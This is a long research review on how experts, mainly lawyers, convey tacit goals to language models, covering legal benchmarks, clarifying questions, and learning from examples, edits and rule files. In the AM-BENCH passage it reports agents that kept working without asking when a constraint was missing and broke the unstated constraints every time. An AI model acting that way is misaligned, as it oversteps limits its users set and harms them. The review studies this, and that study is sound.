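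Most participants kept the final review for people. One thought that setting goals, making trade-offs and weighing a client's priorities were core legal work that doesn't suit automation. Another thought human review was necessary partly because nobody can specify every check in advance, as Shankar and colleagues also suspected. A few would let AI do anything if a person gave it the context and oversaw the work.

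Swoopes and colleagues relied on people's accounts of their own habits. They didn't watch anyone draft with a model or check whether the result matched what the person wanted. Only eight of the 22 interviewees had the title of lawyer, attorney, associate or general counsel, so the interviews are better evidence of the range of practices than of how common each one is.

### Trials with law students

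No published study appears to isolate how well lawyers steer language models by comparing what a lawyer got from a model with what she intended. The controlled trials measure general quality and speed instead, and nearly all of them use students.

The best-known study is *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026), which first appeared as a working paper in 2025. In it, 127 law students each completed six tasks, such as writing to a client, analysing a complaint and drafting a contract. Each student did two tasks without AI, two with OpenAI's o1-preview, and two with Vincent AI, a legal tool that bases its answers on legal sources. The researchers assigned these conditions at random. They graded the work for accuracy, analysis, organisation, clarity and professionalism (Needham, 2025, *New Research from Michigan Law Professors Supports Real-World Value of AI*).

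Both o1-preview and Vincent improved the work on four of the six tasks. LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025) reports gains of roughly 10% to 28% with o1-preview and 8% to 15% with Vincent. The published paper found that productivity rose by 50% to 130% in five tasks. These models date from 2024, and current ones are far stronger.

Neither tool improved quality on the only contract, a non-disclosure agreement. This result can't show that contracts depend more on what a particular client wants, because the graders weren't comparing the agreements with any real client's wishes. The students may have written good agreements without help, since non-disclosure agreements are short and fairly standard, but one task isn't enough to tell.

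*Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) reports an earlier trial with 59 students, in which GPT-4 improved the quality of their work only slightly and inconsistently. Where the model did help, the weakest students gained most. A competent default draft would probably help a lawyer less if she could write it herself.

Later trials don't measure fit to a lawyer's intention either. In April 2026, Schwarcz and three colleagues published a trial of legal reasoning with about 100 students, according to the blog Midwest Frontier AI. Students who used AI early on did better later even without it, as Schwarcz explains in *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, an American Arbitration Association podcast episode. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports a trial in which people used an AI tool to review debt cases that a court may decide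 because the defendant never responded. The tool made them faster and more accurate, but accuracy in such a review is different from fit to one lawyer's intention. The paper's survey of earlier work includes only one study with practising lawyers, which had four participants.

### Benchmarks of legal work

Benchmarks use harder tasks and newer models. Zhang and colleagues collected the best published results as of autumn 2026, and the table shows some of them. The first benchmark comes from Harvey, which sells AI tools to law firms, and the last three come from micro1, which employs Zhang and colleagues.

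| Benchmark | Best score | What the score counts |
|---|---|---|
| Legal Agent Benchmark | 25% | Tasks that meet every criterion |
| Legal Research Bench | 55% | Tasks that meet every criterion |
| ContractBench | 58% | Weighted credit for criteria met |
| LegalReasonBench | 51% | Weighted credit for criteria met |
| RedlineBench | 50% | Credit weighted by turn |

Progress has been fast, as the best score on Harvey's benchmark was only about 7% in May. Scores also depend heavily on the scoring rule. A separate evaluation of the same benchmark found that the best model without added tools met about 83% of individual criteria. A draft that misses the other 17% may satisfy a lawyer who can find and fix the problems, but may not satisfy someone who has to rely on it unedited.

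All five benchmarks measure general quality, because they judge the work against criteria fixed in advance and no lawyer guides the model toward the result she wants. As with FrontierCode, the scores don't distinguish a lack of ability from a failure to infer what someone wanted.

Comparisons with human lawyers have a similar limitation. LawNext's *AI Tools Match or Exceed Human Lawyers in Contract Drafting Benchmark Study* (2025) describes a test in which AI tools and lawyers did the same tasks, supplied by practising attorneys. Giving both the same instructions makes the comparison fair, but removes the advantage a lawyer gets from knowing her client. People in the same study were asked what would make them use AI more. Easier checking of outputs came first (35%), followed by better management of context (23%) and greater accuracy (21%).

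*DLawBench* (2026) has 26 models play the lawyer in a consultation and scores whether they draw missing facts out of the client, separately from how they resolve the matter. But these are facts about the case, so the test doesn't cover preferences that the client can't put into words.

### What shorter prompts cost

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) did vary how much of the task the prompt explained, though it covered 44 occupations, not just law. Its benchmark has 1,320 tasks, each based on a real piece of work, such as a legal brief. The professionals who wrote the tasks had an average of 14 years' experience. For 220 of the tasks, others in the same occupation compared a model's work with a human professional's without knowing which was which.

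The best model in the original study, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional in 47.6% of comparisons. *GDPVAL* (Arora, 2025) reports that GPT-5.2 had reached 70.9% by December 2025. Stronger models have followed. These scores measure what a model can produce from a full brief. Patwardhan and colleagues deliberately left out tasks that involve extensive tacit knowledge or communication between people, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that the lawyer could get the clause she wants.

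The researchers also shortened the prompts to an average of 42% of their original length. The short versions no longer explained where to find particular data in the attached files, how to approach the problem, or exactly how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse on them, and struggled in particular to work out the missing context. This context wasn't hard to put into words, since the full prompts included it. GPT-5 did worse because the short prompts left it out, even though the model still had the attached files.

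The experiment used only GPT-5, and newer models may recover more from the files. It also doesn't show how well a professional would have done with the same short prompt. A new associate might have struggled too, but could have asked for clarification.

The evidence from masked contracts and short prompts suggests that written precedents reduce the problem but don't remove it. A model can recover a lot from a good file, especially when the client wants what most clients want. The lawyer still has to tell the model whatever is unusual about the deal, and nobody has measured how well lawyers can do that.

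Patwardhan and colleagues also worked out when it pays to try a model first. On average, a professional needed 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to assess a model's attempt. Let w be the chance that the attempt is good enough, and suppose the professional does the whole task herself if it isn't. Ignoring the model's own running time, the expected time in minutes is:

109 + (1 − w) × 404

The average time is below the 404 minutes she would take alone only if w is more than 109 / 404, or 27%. For GPT-5, w was set at 39.0%, the rate at which graders preferred the model's work. An expert with a tacit goal should instead use the rate at which she would accept the work herself, which could be much lower. If only one attempt in five suits her, she will spend 432 minutes on average and would do better to start on her own.

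The model is more worth trying if the lawyer can reject a bad draft quickly. If assessing a draft took her ten minutes, trying the model once would save her time on average even if she accepted only one draft in 40. She can recognize a bad clause within seconds, but she can't reject a long contract that quickly, because one word deep in the text may decide whether she can accept it.

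## Whether clarifying questions help

An associate who received the lawyer's first prompt would probably ask a few questions before drafting, such as whether the software will hold patient records and how much the client is paying for it. The lawyer could answer in seconds, and her answers would supply much of what she had left unsaid. A language model could ask the same questions. Researchers have often tested whether models do this and whether the answers help, but mostly on tasks where somebody has already written down the answers.

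### Choosing a question

Suppose the lawyer has asked for a less aggressive clause, and the model can think of four readings that seem equally likely. She may want gentler wording throughout, gentler wording in one sentence, a lower cap, or fewer exceptions to the cap. The uncertainty among four equally likely readings is log₂ 4, or 2 bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in the toss of a fair coin. The expected information gain of a question is how much of this uncertainty the answer should remove on average:

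gain = H(G) − Σ P(a) × H(G | a)

H(G) is the uncertainty about the goal before the question, P(a) is the probability of answer a, and H(G | a) is the uncertainty that remains after that answer.

The question "Is the problem the wording or the terms?" splits the four readings into two pairs. Either answer leaves two readings, or 1 bit of uncertainty, so the question removes 1 of the original 2 bits. "Should I lower the cap?" splits them three and one. She has a one in four chance of saying yes, which leaves one reading and no uncertainty. If she says no, three readings remain, with 1.58 bits of uncertainty. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.75 × 1.58, or 1.19 bits, so this question removes only 0.81 bits.

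These figures assume that she knows the answer. Suppose she isn't sure what bothers her about the draft, and her answer to the first question is right only 75% of the time. Her answer then raises the probability of the two readings it favors from 25% to 37.5% each and lowers the other two to 12.5% each. This reduces the model's uncertainty from 2 bits to 1.81, a gain of only 0.19 bits. Two firm answers would give the model more information than ten like this. Asking again wouldn't help much, since she would probably repeat any mistake. And if the model took her answer as certain, it would rule out the right reading a quarter of the time.

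Information gain also ignores how much a question matters. Asking whether to number the paragraphs might yield a full bit of information but make no difference to the deal. *Ask Before You Optimize* (2026), which covers business problems that software has to turn into mathematics, uses a stricter standard. It counts a question as correct only if the answer reveals a fact that can change how the problem is set up.

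### Whether models ask unprompted

In *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, Sikes and Sreedharan (2026) gave four small open models planning puzzles in which a robot knew only some of its user's goals. The models also saw the plan the user expected the robot to follow, which contained clues to the missing goals. None asked a question, but the prompts had told them to name the user's goals. Because asking a question instead would have meant ignoring those instructions, the result is weak evidence about ordinary conversations.

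In *AM-BENCH*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave models more opportunity to ask clarifying questions. They took 48 computer tasks, such as setting permissions on a shared directory, and wrote six vaguer versions of each, in which the goal, context or constraints were ambiguous or missing. Five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro, attempted every version in each of four harnesses, the programs that manage a model's context and run its tools.

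Nobody answered the agents' questions, so the last column of the table is an estimate. It assumes that an agent that asked would have done as well as it did with full instructions, which led to an average success rate of 76.5%.

| What was unclear | Runs in which the agent asked | Success | Estimated success with answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal missing | 31.8% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Goal ambiguous | 13.2% | 25.0% | 31.6% |
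| Context missing | 15.6% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Context ambiguous | 11.7% | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Constraint missing | 4.9% | 0.0% | 3.2% |
| Constraint ambiguous | 5.8% | 33.7% | 36.8% |

Agents asked clarifying questions most often when they had no goal. When a constraint was missing, such as a ban on opening certain files, they kept working. They finished 77.5% of those tasks and broke the unstated constraints every time. This is bad for the lawyer, because much of what she leaves out limits how the model may change the clause. She never told it to keep the exception for fraud, and her request for a gentler tone wouldn't have prompted it to ask.

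The harness made a large difference for some models. DeepSeek V4 Pro asked clarifying questions in 47.3% of the vaguer runs with the NullClaw harness and in 3.0% with OpenClaw, while GPT-5.6 Sol asked in only 10.5% with NullClaw. Model averages ranged from 6.8% to 18.2%, and averages for the three harnesses other than NullClaw ranged from 8.5% to 10.7%. So a model's low rate of asking isn't fixed, and developers may be able to raise it without retraining. However, these agents were working on their own, and a chat assistant might ask more.

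### Whether asking pays

*Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023), an early study of language models as interviewers, introduced GATE, a method in which the model asks users questions or invents borderline cases for them to judge. In trials on content recommendation, moral reasoning and email validation, people's responses were often more informative than prompts they wrote or examples they labelled. People also reported that responding took less effort.

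Models answer too soon partly because training that rewards each reply separately favors a confident guess over a question. *CollabLLM* (2025) instead simulates how the conversation would continue after a reply and rewards the model for the eventual result, so a question can be rewarded for leading to a better answer. In a study with 201 people, this training raised users' satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time they spent by 10.4%.

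Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) measured how much answers to clarifying questions help with software tasks. They took bug reports and feature requests from SWE-bench Verified and removed details such as error messages or the expected behaviour. One model asked questions, GPT-5 answered them from the full report, and a separate coding agent then attempted the task. The agent was the same throughout, so only the questions varied. The table covers 250 tasks.

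| Who asked the questions | Questions per task | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 22.4% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 5.2 | 29.6% |
| GPT-5 | 5.1 | 35.6% |
| A small model trained to ask | 3.0 | 36.8% |
| Nobody, but the agent had the full report | 0 | 41.6% |

The agent scored 19.2 percentage points lower when information was missing, and the trained model's questions recovered 14.4 of those points, or three quarters. The trained model solved three more tasks than GPT-5, so the two did about equally well, but the trained model asked 41% fewer questions.

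It did this partly by asking more often about errors, the kind of information most closely associated with success. Given a vague report of unwanted spaces in a PDF, the trained model asked for screenshots of the correct and incorrect output. GPT-5 asked, among other things, whether the spaces were explicit or came from the typesetting program's "glue", which few users would know. In general, users could more easily answer questions about things they could see or copy, such as "Which Python version?", than questions like "What is the optimal version?"

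Extra questions stopped helping after a point, and the share that the user could answer fell as the number rose. Vijayvargiya and colleagues also trained a version without any reward for answerable questions. It asked 2.5 questions per task, 34% of them answerable, but the agent solved only 24.4% of tasks, barely more than with no questions. They conclude that unanswerable questions do harm by cluttering the agent's context. That can't be the whole explanation, because 34% of GPT-5 Nano's questions were also answerable, yet they raised success to 29.6%.

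Answers to clarifying questions can also mislead a model. When Sikes and Sreedharan told their models to ask questions, the share of block-stacking puzzles that Google's Gemma got completely right rose from 11% to 47%. But on puzzles about planetary rovers, Alibaba's Qwen's share fell from 43% to 32%. Across the puzzles, Qwen became much more likely to add goals that the user didn't have. This may be partly because the model playing the user sometimes included false statements in its answers. An expert who is unsure of her goal could mislead a model in the same way.

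### Deciding when to ask

Two methods from June 2026 try to limit questions to the cases where they should help. Real requests have too many possible readings for a model to calculate expected information gain exactly. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to approximate it. They know the user's true goal during training, so they reward each question by how much the answer raises the probability the model assigns to that goal. The reward for not asking is zero, and the reward for a question that adds confusion can be negative, so the model learns when not to ask. The simulated user answers only specific questions, because a user who volunteered everything would make any question look good.

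Deng and colleagues tested the model alongside five agents that handled customer service for a shop and an airline. The model asked 1.2 questions per task and raised average success from 23.6% to 27.3%. An untrained model more than four times its size asked 2.6 questions per task and lowered success slightly, to 23.0%. The gains look small partly because some of the agents were weak. One succeeded in 15.4% of tasks without questions and only 18.0% when given the full request from the start, so even perfect questions could have helped it very little.

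In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026), the model reports two numbers at every step: its confidence in its next action, and how incomplete the request seems, from 0 to 1. If the second number reaches 0.5, the model must ask the user for clarification. A single confidence score isn't enough to decide when to ask. It may be low only because the task is hard, and asking the user wouldn't make the task easier.

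Matsnev tested the method on household and shopping tasks, with half of the requests deliberately incomplete. On the household tasks, it scored 73% and 36% higher than two methods that use a single confidence score. The measure penalises both missed gaps and needless questions. The method did worse on the shopping tasks, where GPT-5.1 caught only about 10% of the incomplete requests. A request for a shirt under a certain price can look complete even if the user also wants it to be black.

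Better detection didn't raise average task success, which was 27.0%, compared with 28.6% for the simplest method. Three of the five benchmarks in that average had no deliberately vague requests, so clarifying questions had little chance to help there. But Matsnev also found that the model sometimes spent so long checking whether a request was complete that it neglected the task.

### Preferences that a question doesn't reach

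In most of these experiments, a simulated user can state the facts that the researchers deleted, so the results are good evidence only about the parts of a goal that a user could state but hasn't. In Matsnev's test, the wording of the question didn't matter, because any request for clarification revealed the whole original.

Questions about qualities that are hard to put into words, such as tone, are also harder to evaluate. *Let Me Clarify* (2026), which deals with subjective attributes, points out that there is no ground truth for checking the answers. If the lawyer says the clause should sound firm but friendly, the only test is whether she accepts a draft the model writes to that description.

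In *Beyond expert users*, Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) studied which preferences people can state when asked. They had 25 people imagine shopping for a sweater and asked each about ten features, such as the neckline and the material. Participants could answer directly, or ask for examples or a technical explanation first. Nobody answered all ten directly. Participants stated a preference in 85% of cases after seeing examples they had requested, and in 75% after an explanation.

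The study counted any written preference and didn't check whether people would stick to it when choosing a real sweater. Some may have made up an answer on the spot, like the shoppers who explained their choice of stockings. Still, the study shows that a question alone often isn't enough, and that people often know when they need to see something first.

Saracay and colleagues then built a shopping test with simulated users who worked the same way. GPT-5.2 led the user to the right item 57.0% of the time when questions could bring out every preference, and 27.7% when some preferences required examples or explanations. The simulator's rules make some drop inevitable for a model that relies on questions, but the models also used their other options poorly. None of them explained technical features, and a fifth of GPT-5.2's questions asked users to confirm something they had already stated clearly.

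The closest match to these harder features in the lawyer's case is data breaches, where she had no view on a separate cap until she saw one. Saracay and colleagues define an "expert user" as someone whose preferences are already complete, so she doesn't count as one, even in her own field.

*MAIA* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested clarifying questions on goals that are hard to put into words. Sixteen people without art training each wrote two briefs for an artist, one with an ordinary chatbot and one with a system that asked multiple-choice questions about things like lighting and composition. They rated the questioning system much higher for helping them think (6.0 out of 7, compared with 4.3), but only slightly higher for how well the final brief matched what they had in mind (5.4 compared with 5.1). With so few participants, the second difference could easily be due to chance.

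Three professional artists compared some of the briefs before and after this help. They saw a larger improvement in how easy the briefs were to work from when the system had asked questions, but these briefs came from only four participants. The questions may therefore have made the briefs more complete without bringing them closer to what people wanted. The participants also worked from scenarios the researchers had written, so few of them would have started with a strong vision.

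None of these studies involved asking experts about their own work. Experts should be able to answer more such questions than the sweater shoppers could. The lawyer, for example, already knows what a secondary cap is. But she would be no better than anyone else at answering a question about a preference she hasn't formed.

### What asking costs

Every question takes time and attention, and users have limited patience for them. Some participants in the art study complained about the wait between questions, and some wanted to skip the questions and type in the details themselves. A question the user can't answer is worse, because she has to either admit she doesn't know or make something up.

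A question can also change what the user thinks about. One participant in the art study hadn't considered the picture's medium or size until the system brought them up, which was useful. But if a model asks the lawyer whether she wants a cap of one, two or three times the annual fees, she may start comparing multiples when her real objection is to a phrase in the second line. To reduce this risk, Wang and colleagues gave every question an "Other" option, let users leave a choice to the artist, and didn't let the system add an idea of its own to the brief unless the user approved it.

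Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, found a drawback of clarifying questions that appears only after users have answered them. In their experiment, 180 people used an assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing a smart lock. Half of them first answered two questions about their preferences. Everyone then received three recommendations, two of which broke a stated requirement. For example, someone who wanted to install the lock herself might get a suitable model that would take two weeks to arrive, when the instructions set a one-week deadline.

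People who had answered questions spent less time reading the recommendations (55 seconds vs. 81) and accepted more of the faulty ones unchanged (52% vs. 39%). They accepted 60% of the faulty recommendations when the fault was in a part they had answered a question about, and 43% when it was elsewhere. Apparently, seeing the assistant respect one preference made people less careful about the rest of that part.

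Some of the extra acceptance was reasonable, because people who had answered questions got recommendations that matched their preferences, while the others got an option chosen at random. Those who had answered questions also accepted more of the correct recommendations (76%, compared with 61%). The participants were ordinary users checking somebody else's list of requirements. A lawyer reviewing her own client's contract should be more careful, but she might still read the cap less closely if the model had just asked her about it.

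### Drafting first and asking about the draft

A model can ask questions at the start or write a draft and ask about that. Which is better depends on how quickly the user can answer, how quickly she can correct a draft, and how sure she is. Suppose the lawyer needs 20 seconds to answer a question and two minutes to correct a wrong guess. If the model would guess wrong 30% of the time, correcting its guesses would take her 36 seconds on average, so it should ask. If it would guess wrong only 5% of the time, the average falls to 6 seconds, so it should guess.

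If she is unsure and 25% of her answers would be wrong, asking takes 20 seconds plus a quarter of two minutes, or 50 seconds in total. Guessing takes 36 seconds, even though the model guesses wrong slightly more often than she does, so the model should write the draft and let her react.

Asking first makes more sense if she might not notice a wrong guess. She can read a short clause at a glance, but a mistaken assumption about patient records could affect a dozen places in a long contract. An agent that might delete files or send emails should also ask first, because some of its mistakes can't be undone.

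Experts' behaviour offers some support for drafting first. Kumar and colleagues watched developers at Microsoft, who were more likely to add knowledge of their project when they asked for revisions than when they asked for new code. Practitioners who graded a model's outputs also added criteria after seeing errors they hadn't imagined.

A draft works better if the model points out the choices it made. In the shopping test, models often showed users an item but described only the features the user had already mentioned. When Saracay and colleagues replaced these descriptions with complete ones, the success rate with GPT-4.1 mini rose from 36% to 46%. For the lawyer, the model could note under the draft that it capped liability at twelve months' fees and made an exception for fraud, then ask whether either choice is wrong. For tone, it could offer two versions of the sentence most likely to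 annoy the vendor's counsel and ask which is closer to what the lawyer wants.

An early draft can lead the user to settle prematurely on what she wants. Wang and colleagues kept their system text-only for this reason, although several participants asked to see pictures. Models that attempt a full answer too soon also tend to rely on it afterwards. Showing two quite different drafts might reduce the first problem, and starting a new chat from a summary might reduce the second. But none of these studies compared asking questions first with drafting first on the same tasks, so the evidence for drafting first is indirect.

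## Learning the goal from examples, edits and written rules

An expert who can't answer a question about tone may still be able to show a model what she means. The lawyer could give it clauses she wrote for earlier clients, let it learn from the changes she makes to its drafts, or write down her standards once and have it read them before every job.

### A few pieces of past work

The simplest way to use past work is to paste it into the prompt. Shaikh, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback*, went further and trained a small model on it. Their method, DITTO, needs fewer than ten examples, which they call demonstrations. It works in three steps:

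- The model trains briefly on the demonstrations.
- It then attempts the same tasks many times. DITTO assumes that the expert's version is better than every attempt and that later attempts are better than earlier ones. A handful of demonstrations therefore yields a large set of comparisons, and the expert doesn't have to judge any of them.
- Further training makes the better text in each comparison more likely, and the cycle repeats.

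In one test, 16 people each thought up four email tasks and wrote two example emails for each of two tasks. They then compared emails for the other two tasks without knowing which method had produced each one. The table shows how often each method beat the other four.

| Method | Comparisons won |
|---|---|
| DITTO, on a small model | 68.8% |
| Ordinary training on the same examples | 55.5% |
| GPT-4 with the examples in the prompt | 51.6% |
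| GPT-4 with a prompt the participant wrote and revised | 46.9% |
| GPT-4 with only the task | 27.3% |

The table only partly supports Shaikh and colleagues' conclusion that people struggle to put their preferences into prompts. Pasting in examples won 66 of 128 comparisons and participants' own prompts won 60, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Many participants were PhD students who were used to prompting.

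DITTO's lead is clearer, but removing GPT-4's habits may explain it as much as learning about the person does. GPT-4's emails were full of stock phrases, such as hoping that a message "finds you well". Similarly, in fiction, training on an author's complete works reversed expert readers' preference for human writing. Chakrabarty and colleagues attribute the reversal to the loss of quirks such as clichés. They found that AI detectors flagged 97% of the passages written from examples in a prompt, but only 3% of those written after training.

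Demonstrations can also show a model outputs it would never have produced itself. One of the researchers judged 500 pairs of the small model's outputs, but training on those choices worked less well than training on four demonstrations, because the outputs were too far from what the researcher wanted. Choosing between outputs worked better when people were steering toward a target image.

DITTO took 15 minutes to train on seven examples, compared with two minutes for ordinary training. The trained models also lost some general skills, and often replied to programming requests that they had no idea how to write code. Switching off the added training when the models were used for other tasks solved this.

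Most people will only paste examples into a prompt. Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Catch Me If You Can?* by asking models to imitate 400 ordinary writers, with five samples from each. When GPT-4o wrote emails, programs trained to recognise each writer had the right person among their top five guesses 60% of the time, up from 29% without samples. For blog posts, the figure rose from 17% to 39%, far below the 95.5% for the bloggers' real posts. Using ten samples instead of two made little difference. More examples therefore don't seem to be an easy remedy, though the models are old and no people judged the results.

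Examples also contain accidental features as well as wanted ones. If all five of the lawyer's old clauses cap liability at twelve months' fees, a model can't tell whether she likes that cap or those clients had little at stake. Choosing the closest precedents could make this worse. When Wang and colleagues picked samples on the same topic as the new email, recognition fell from 69% to 36%, perhaps because similar samples make it harder to identify what stays constant in a person's writing. A separate measure based on explicit features of style hardly changed, though.

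### Inferring preferences from corrections

Corrections take less work from the expert, since she would have fixed the draft anyway. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test called PRELUDE and a method called CIPHER. After each edit, CIPHER has a language model describe the preference that would best explain the change, and stores the description with a record of the document. For a new document, CIPHER finds up to five similar earlier ones, merges their descriptions and adds the result to the prompt.

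In the test, GPT-4 played a user with hidden preferences that depended on the type of document. Over 200 rounds, CIPHER reduced the amount of editing by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails. It failed most often when inferring the preference from an edit, and often missed, for example, that the user wanted brief text.

A small example shows why this step is hard. Suppose the lawyer corrects two emails to the vendor's counsel:

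- "We demand the uptime figures by Friday, as we discussed on the phone" becomes "We request the uptime figures by Friday".
- "We insist on an audit right, as we said in our last email" becomes "We propose an audit right".

She has shortened both drafts and softened one verb in each. At least two rules would explain each kind of edit. To tell the rules apart, the model could draft an email to a different vendor's counsel that gives a reason the reader hasn't heard: "We require notice of any breach within 24 hours, because the clinics must report it within three days."

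| Rule that fits both edits | What she would do to the third draft |
|---|---|
| Soften demanding verbs for everyone | Change "require" |
| Soften them only for this vendor's counsel | Leave "require" |
| Keep every email short | Cut the reason |
| Cut only what the reader already knows | Keep the reason |

The model would have learned nothing new from a third email to the same counsel with another reminder at the end, because all four rules would predict the same edits as before. Even the better draft isn't conclusive, because if she leaves "require" alone, she may just regard the 24-hour deadline as non-negotiable. It might be quicker to ask her whether she always wants softer verbs or only with this counsel, since she could probably answer.

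*Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples* (Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) argues that edits also depend on the model's first draft. A user who starts from an acceptable draft may never show what she would have written herself. The paper's method, PROSE, learns from texts the user wrote alone. It writes a draft from its current description of her preferences, compares the draft with her text and revises the description. It then checks each preference against her other texts and drops any that those texts don't support. PROSE did 33% better than CIPHER, but a language model again played the user. The check removes preferences that fit only one text, but it couldn't choose between the lawyer's four rules because both of her emails support all of them.

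### Edits by real people

Gröner and Chiou (2026), in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, tried simplified versions of these methods with real people. Thirty participants each revised ten summaries for either children or busy managers. In one group the model learned nothing from the edits, in another it was given up to five previous edits, and in a third it kept a list of inferred preferences. When GPT-4o simulated the participants, both ways of learning helped after a single edit. With people, showing the model previous edits brought no significant improvement.

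The group with the list did improve, but it had only eight people, who mostly cut sentences. Gröner and Chiou attribute the improvement to fatigue and low effort, and conclude that neither method helped. They also excluded more than half of the people who finished, mostly for rushing or leaving the first summary unchanged. The study is too small to rule out a modest benefit, but it gives good reason to doubt the size of the gains in simulations. GPT-4o's edits were more extreme and more consistent than people's, which made its preferences easier to infer.

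The inferred preferences also lacked detail. The model wrote that a user had "shortened the summary significantly", but it didn't record the length before or after the edit, and later summaries didn't get shorter. It rarely recorded which parts users had removed or why.

Some edits add facts the model never had. In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) analysed 30,000 medical visits where clinicians had edited notes drafted by AI. They estimate that more than 45% of the edited notes contained at least one addition that the model's information didn't support. A doctor might add a test result that had just arrived. A model that trains on such edits can learn to make up test results.

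The researchers tested this on hospital summaries. GPT-5.5 simulated the edits, based on what clinicians had actually written. Three small models trained on the edited summaries covered more of what clinicians considered important, but also made more unsupported statements. Nurse practitioners compared summaries for ten admissions, and in eight they found the untrained model's version better supported by the records. When the researchers first removed unsupported edits from the training data, the trained model's version was at least as well supported in nine of the ten.

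Jeong and colleagues also tried to separate personal preferences from improvements that any clinician would want. Their automatic labels matched the experts' majority view on only 13 of 25 edits, and the experts were unanimous on only 16. An edit often doesn't show whether it reflects one person's taste or a shared standard. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) compared several ways of training on edits and found that no single method was always best, but a combination worked best in both areas tested.

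### Rules that carry over between sessions

An expert can also write her standards down. Programmers often keep a rule file, such as AGENTS.md, which a coding agent reads at the start of each session. A skill file gives instructions for one kind of task. Claude first sees only a short description of each skill and loads the full instructions if they seem relevant, according to Anthropic's *Elevate Claude's design using skills*.

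In *From Correctness to Collaboration*, Dong, Sampath and colleagues (2025) analysed 91 rule files from a large technology company. In them, engineers told agents to reuse existing functions, run the tests and avoid changes nobody had asked for. One rule said that the style of the surrounding code "takes precedence over general style guides". Such a rule is useful when a standard is hard to describe, because it points the agent to examples.

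Rule files have had little measured effect on whether agents complete tasks. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four agents on 138 tasks from 12 software projects, with and without the developers' own files. The agents generally followed the instructions, but the developers' files raised success by 2.4% on average and files written by a model lowered it by 2%, and both differences could be chance. Both kinds of file increased costs by roughly a fifth.

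*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that an average like this can hide both helpful and harmful rules. It describes narrow rules that prevent a known failure as more promising. The larger problem for tacit goals is that success meant passing tests. A developer may write a rule file mainly to make working code fit the project, and these tests couldn't detect most of that benefit. A better experiment would have maintainers review patches written with and without the file.

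Skill files have shown larger effects. In *SkillsBench* (2026), curated skills raised success rates by 18.2 to 24.8 percentage points, while skills the agents wrote themselves lowered them by 8.1 to 11.5. *Knowledge or Calculator?* (2026) found a similar contrast on financial tasks, where the average score was 0.366 without skills, 0.528 with curated skills and 0.371 with model-written ones. But curated skills added 0.278 in portfolio construction, where they included working code, and only 0.054 in fundamental analysis. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from better tools rather than an expert's judgement.

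Rule files also tend to grow, and models follow each instruction less reliably as more accumulate. Splitting the rules into separate skills helps only if the agent picks the right one, and *SkillJuror* (2026) cites evidence that agents with large skill libraries sometimes fail to. Rules can also conflict with the task. *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* (2026) describes an earlier test on software projects where skills helped little and sometimes made results worse when they clashed with the project.

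Outdated rules are a problem because agents tend to obey them. If the lawyer's firm stops accepting twelve-month caps but nobody updates the file, the model will probably keep writing them. Anthropic recommends revising a skill as the user's standards change, which requires ongoing work.

### What the methods ask and what they reach

None of these studies compares all three methods with the same experts, so the table is a rough judgement.

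| Method | Expert's time | Unsaid | Hard to word | Still forming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past work | Little, if suitable pieces exist | Only what the pieces happen to show | Best chance | Not reached |
| Edits | Little beyond the editing itself, but over many drafts | The missing fact, but not when it applies | Partly, if the reason can be inferred | Picks up changes of mind |
| Written rules | Time to write them, then upkeep | Well | Poorly, unless they point to examples | May fix a preference too early |

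Editing takes time even if the model learns nothing from it. Gröner and Chiou's participants spent an average of 28 minutes on their ten summaries. But direct revisions can be valuable as training data, as designers' revisions were. The methods can also be combined. Adding PROSE's written preferences to a prompt that already contained examples improved results by up to 9%.

### When the new case is different

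A sceptic would say that past work records what the expert wanted in past circumstances. Suppose the lawyer accepted a twelve-month cap in her last ten deals, none of which involved patient records. A model that learns from those deals will predict the cap with high confidence, and ten more like them would raise that confidence. But her eleventh client's software holds patient records. The earlier deals can't show that the cap depended on the absence of such records, because all ten lacked them.

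Gao and colleagues found that applying a preference to the wrong document can be worse than applying none. They tested a version that learned from every edit but inferred a single preference for all documents. It reduced editing by 14% for emails but increased it by 20% for summaries, where a style that suited one type of document could be wrong for the next. CIPHER avoided much of this problem by looking up similar documents. But the type of document was usually clear from the text, whereas what distinguishes the lawyer's new deal may appear only in her notes, or nowhere. In that case, the most similarly worded deal could be the wrong precedent.

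Preferences seem to transfer to similar tasks. DITTO's participants judged emails for tasks that were not among the training examples, although the same person had thought up all the tasks. There is little evidence on whether preferences transfer to less similar tasks. Wang and colleagues always used samples from the same genre as the new text, because they had no collection of the same people writing in several genres. In the study of masked contracts, models were much less reliable on unusual terms than on normal ones.

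The sceptic's argument is strongest when the lawyer gives the model only old clauses. Telling it that this client holds patient records may help more than another ten precedents. She has to notice that the difference matters, but an expert is more likely to notice than most people. The model could help by listing the terms it copied from earlier deals and the facts each one seems to depend on. Researchers could test this by giving a model a lawyer's old contracts and a new deal that differs in one important respect, then checking whether it keeps the old term, changes it or asks.
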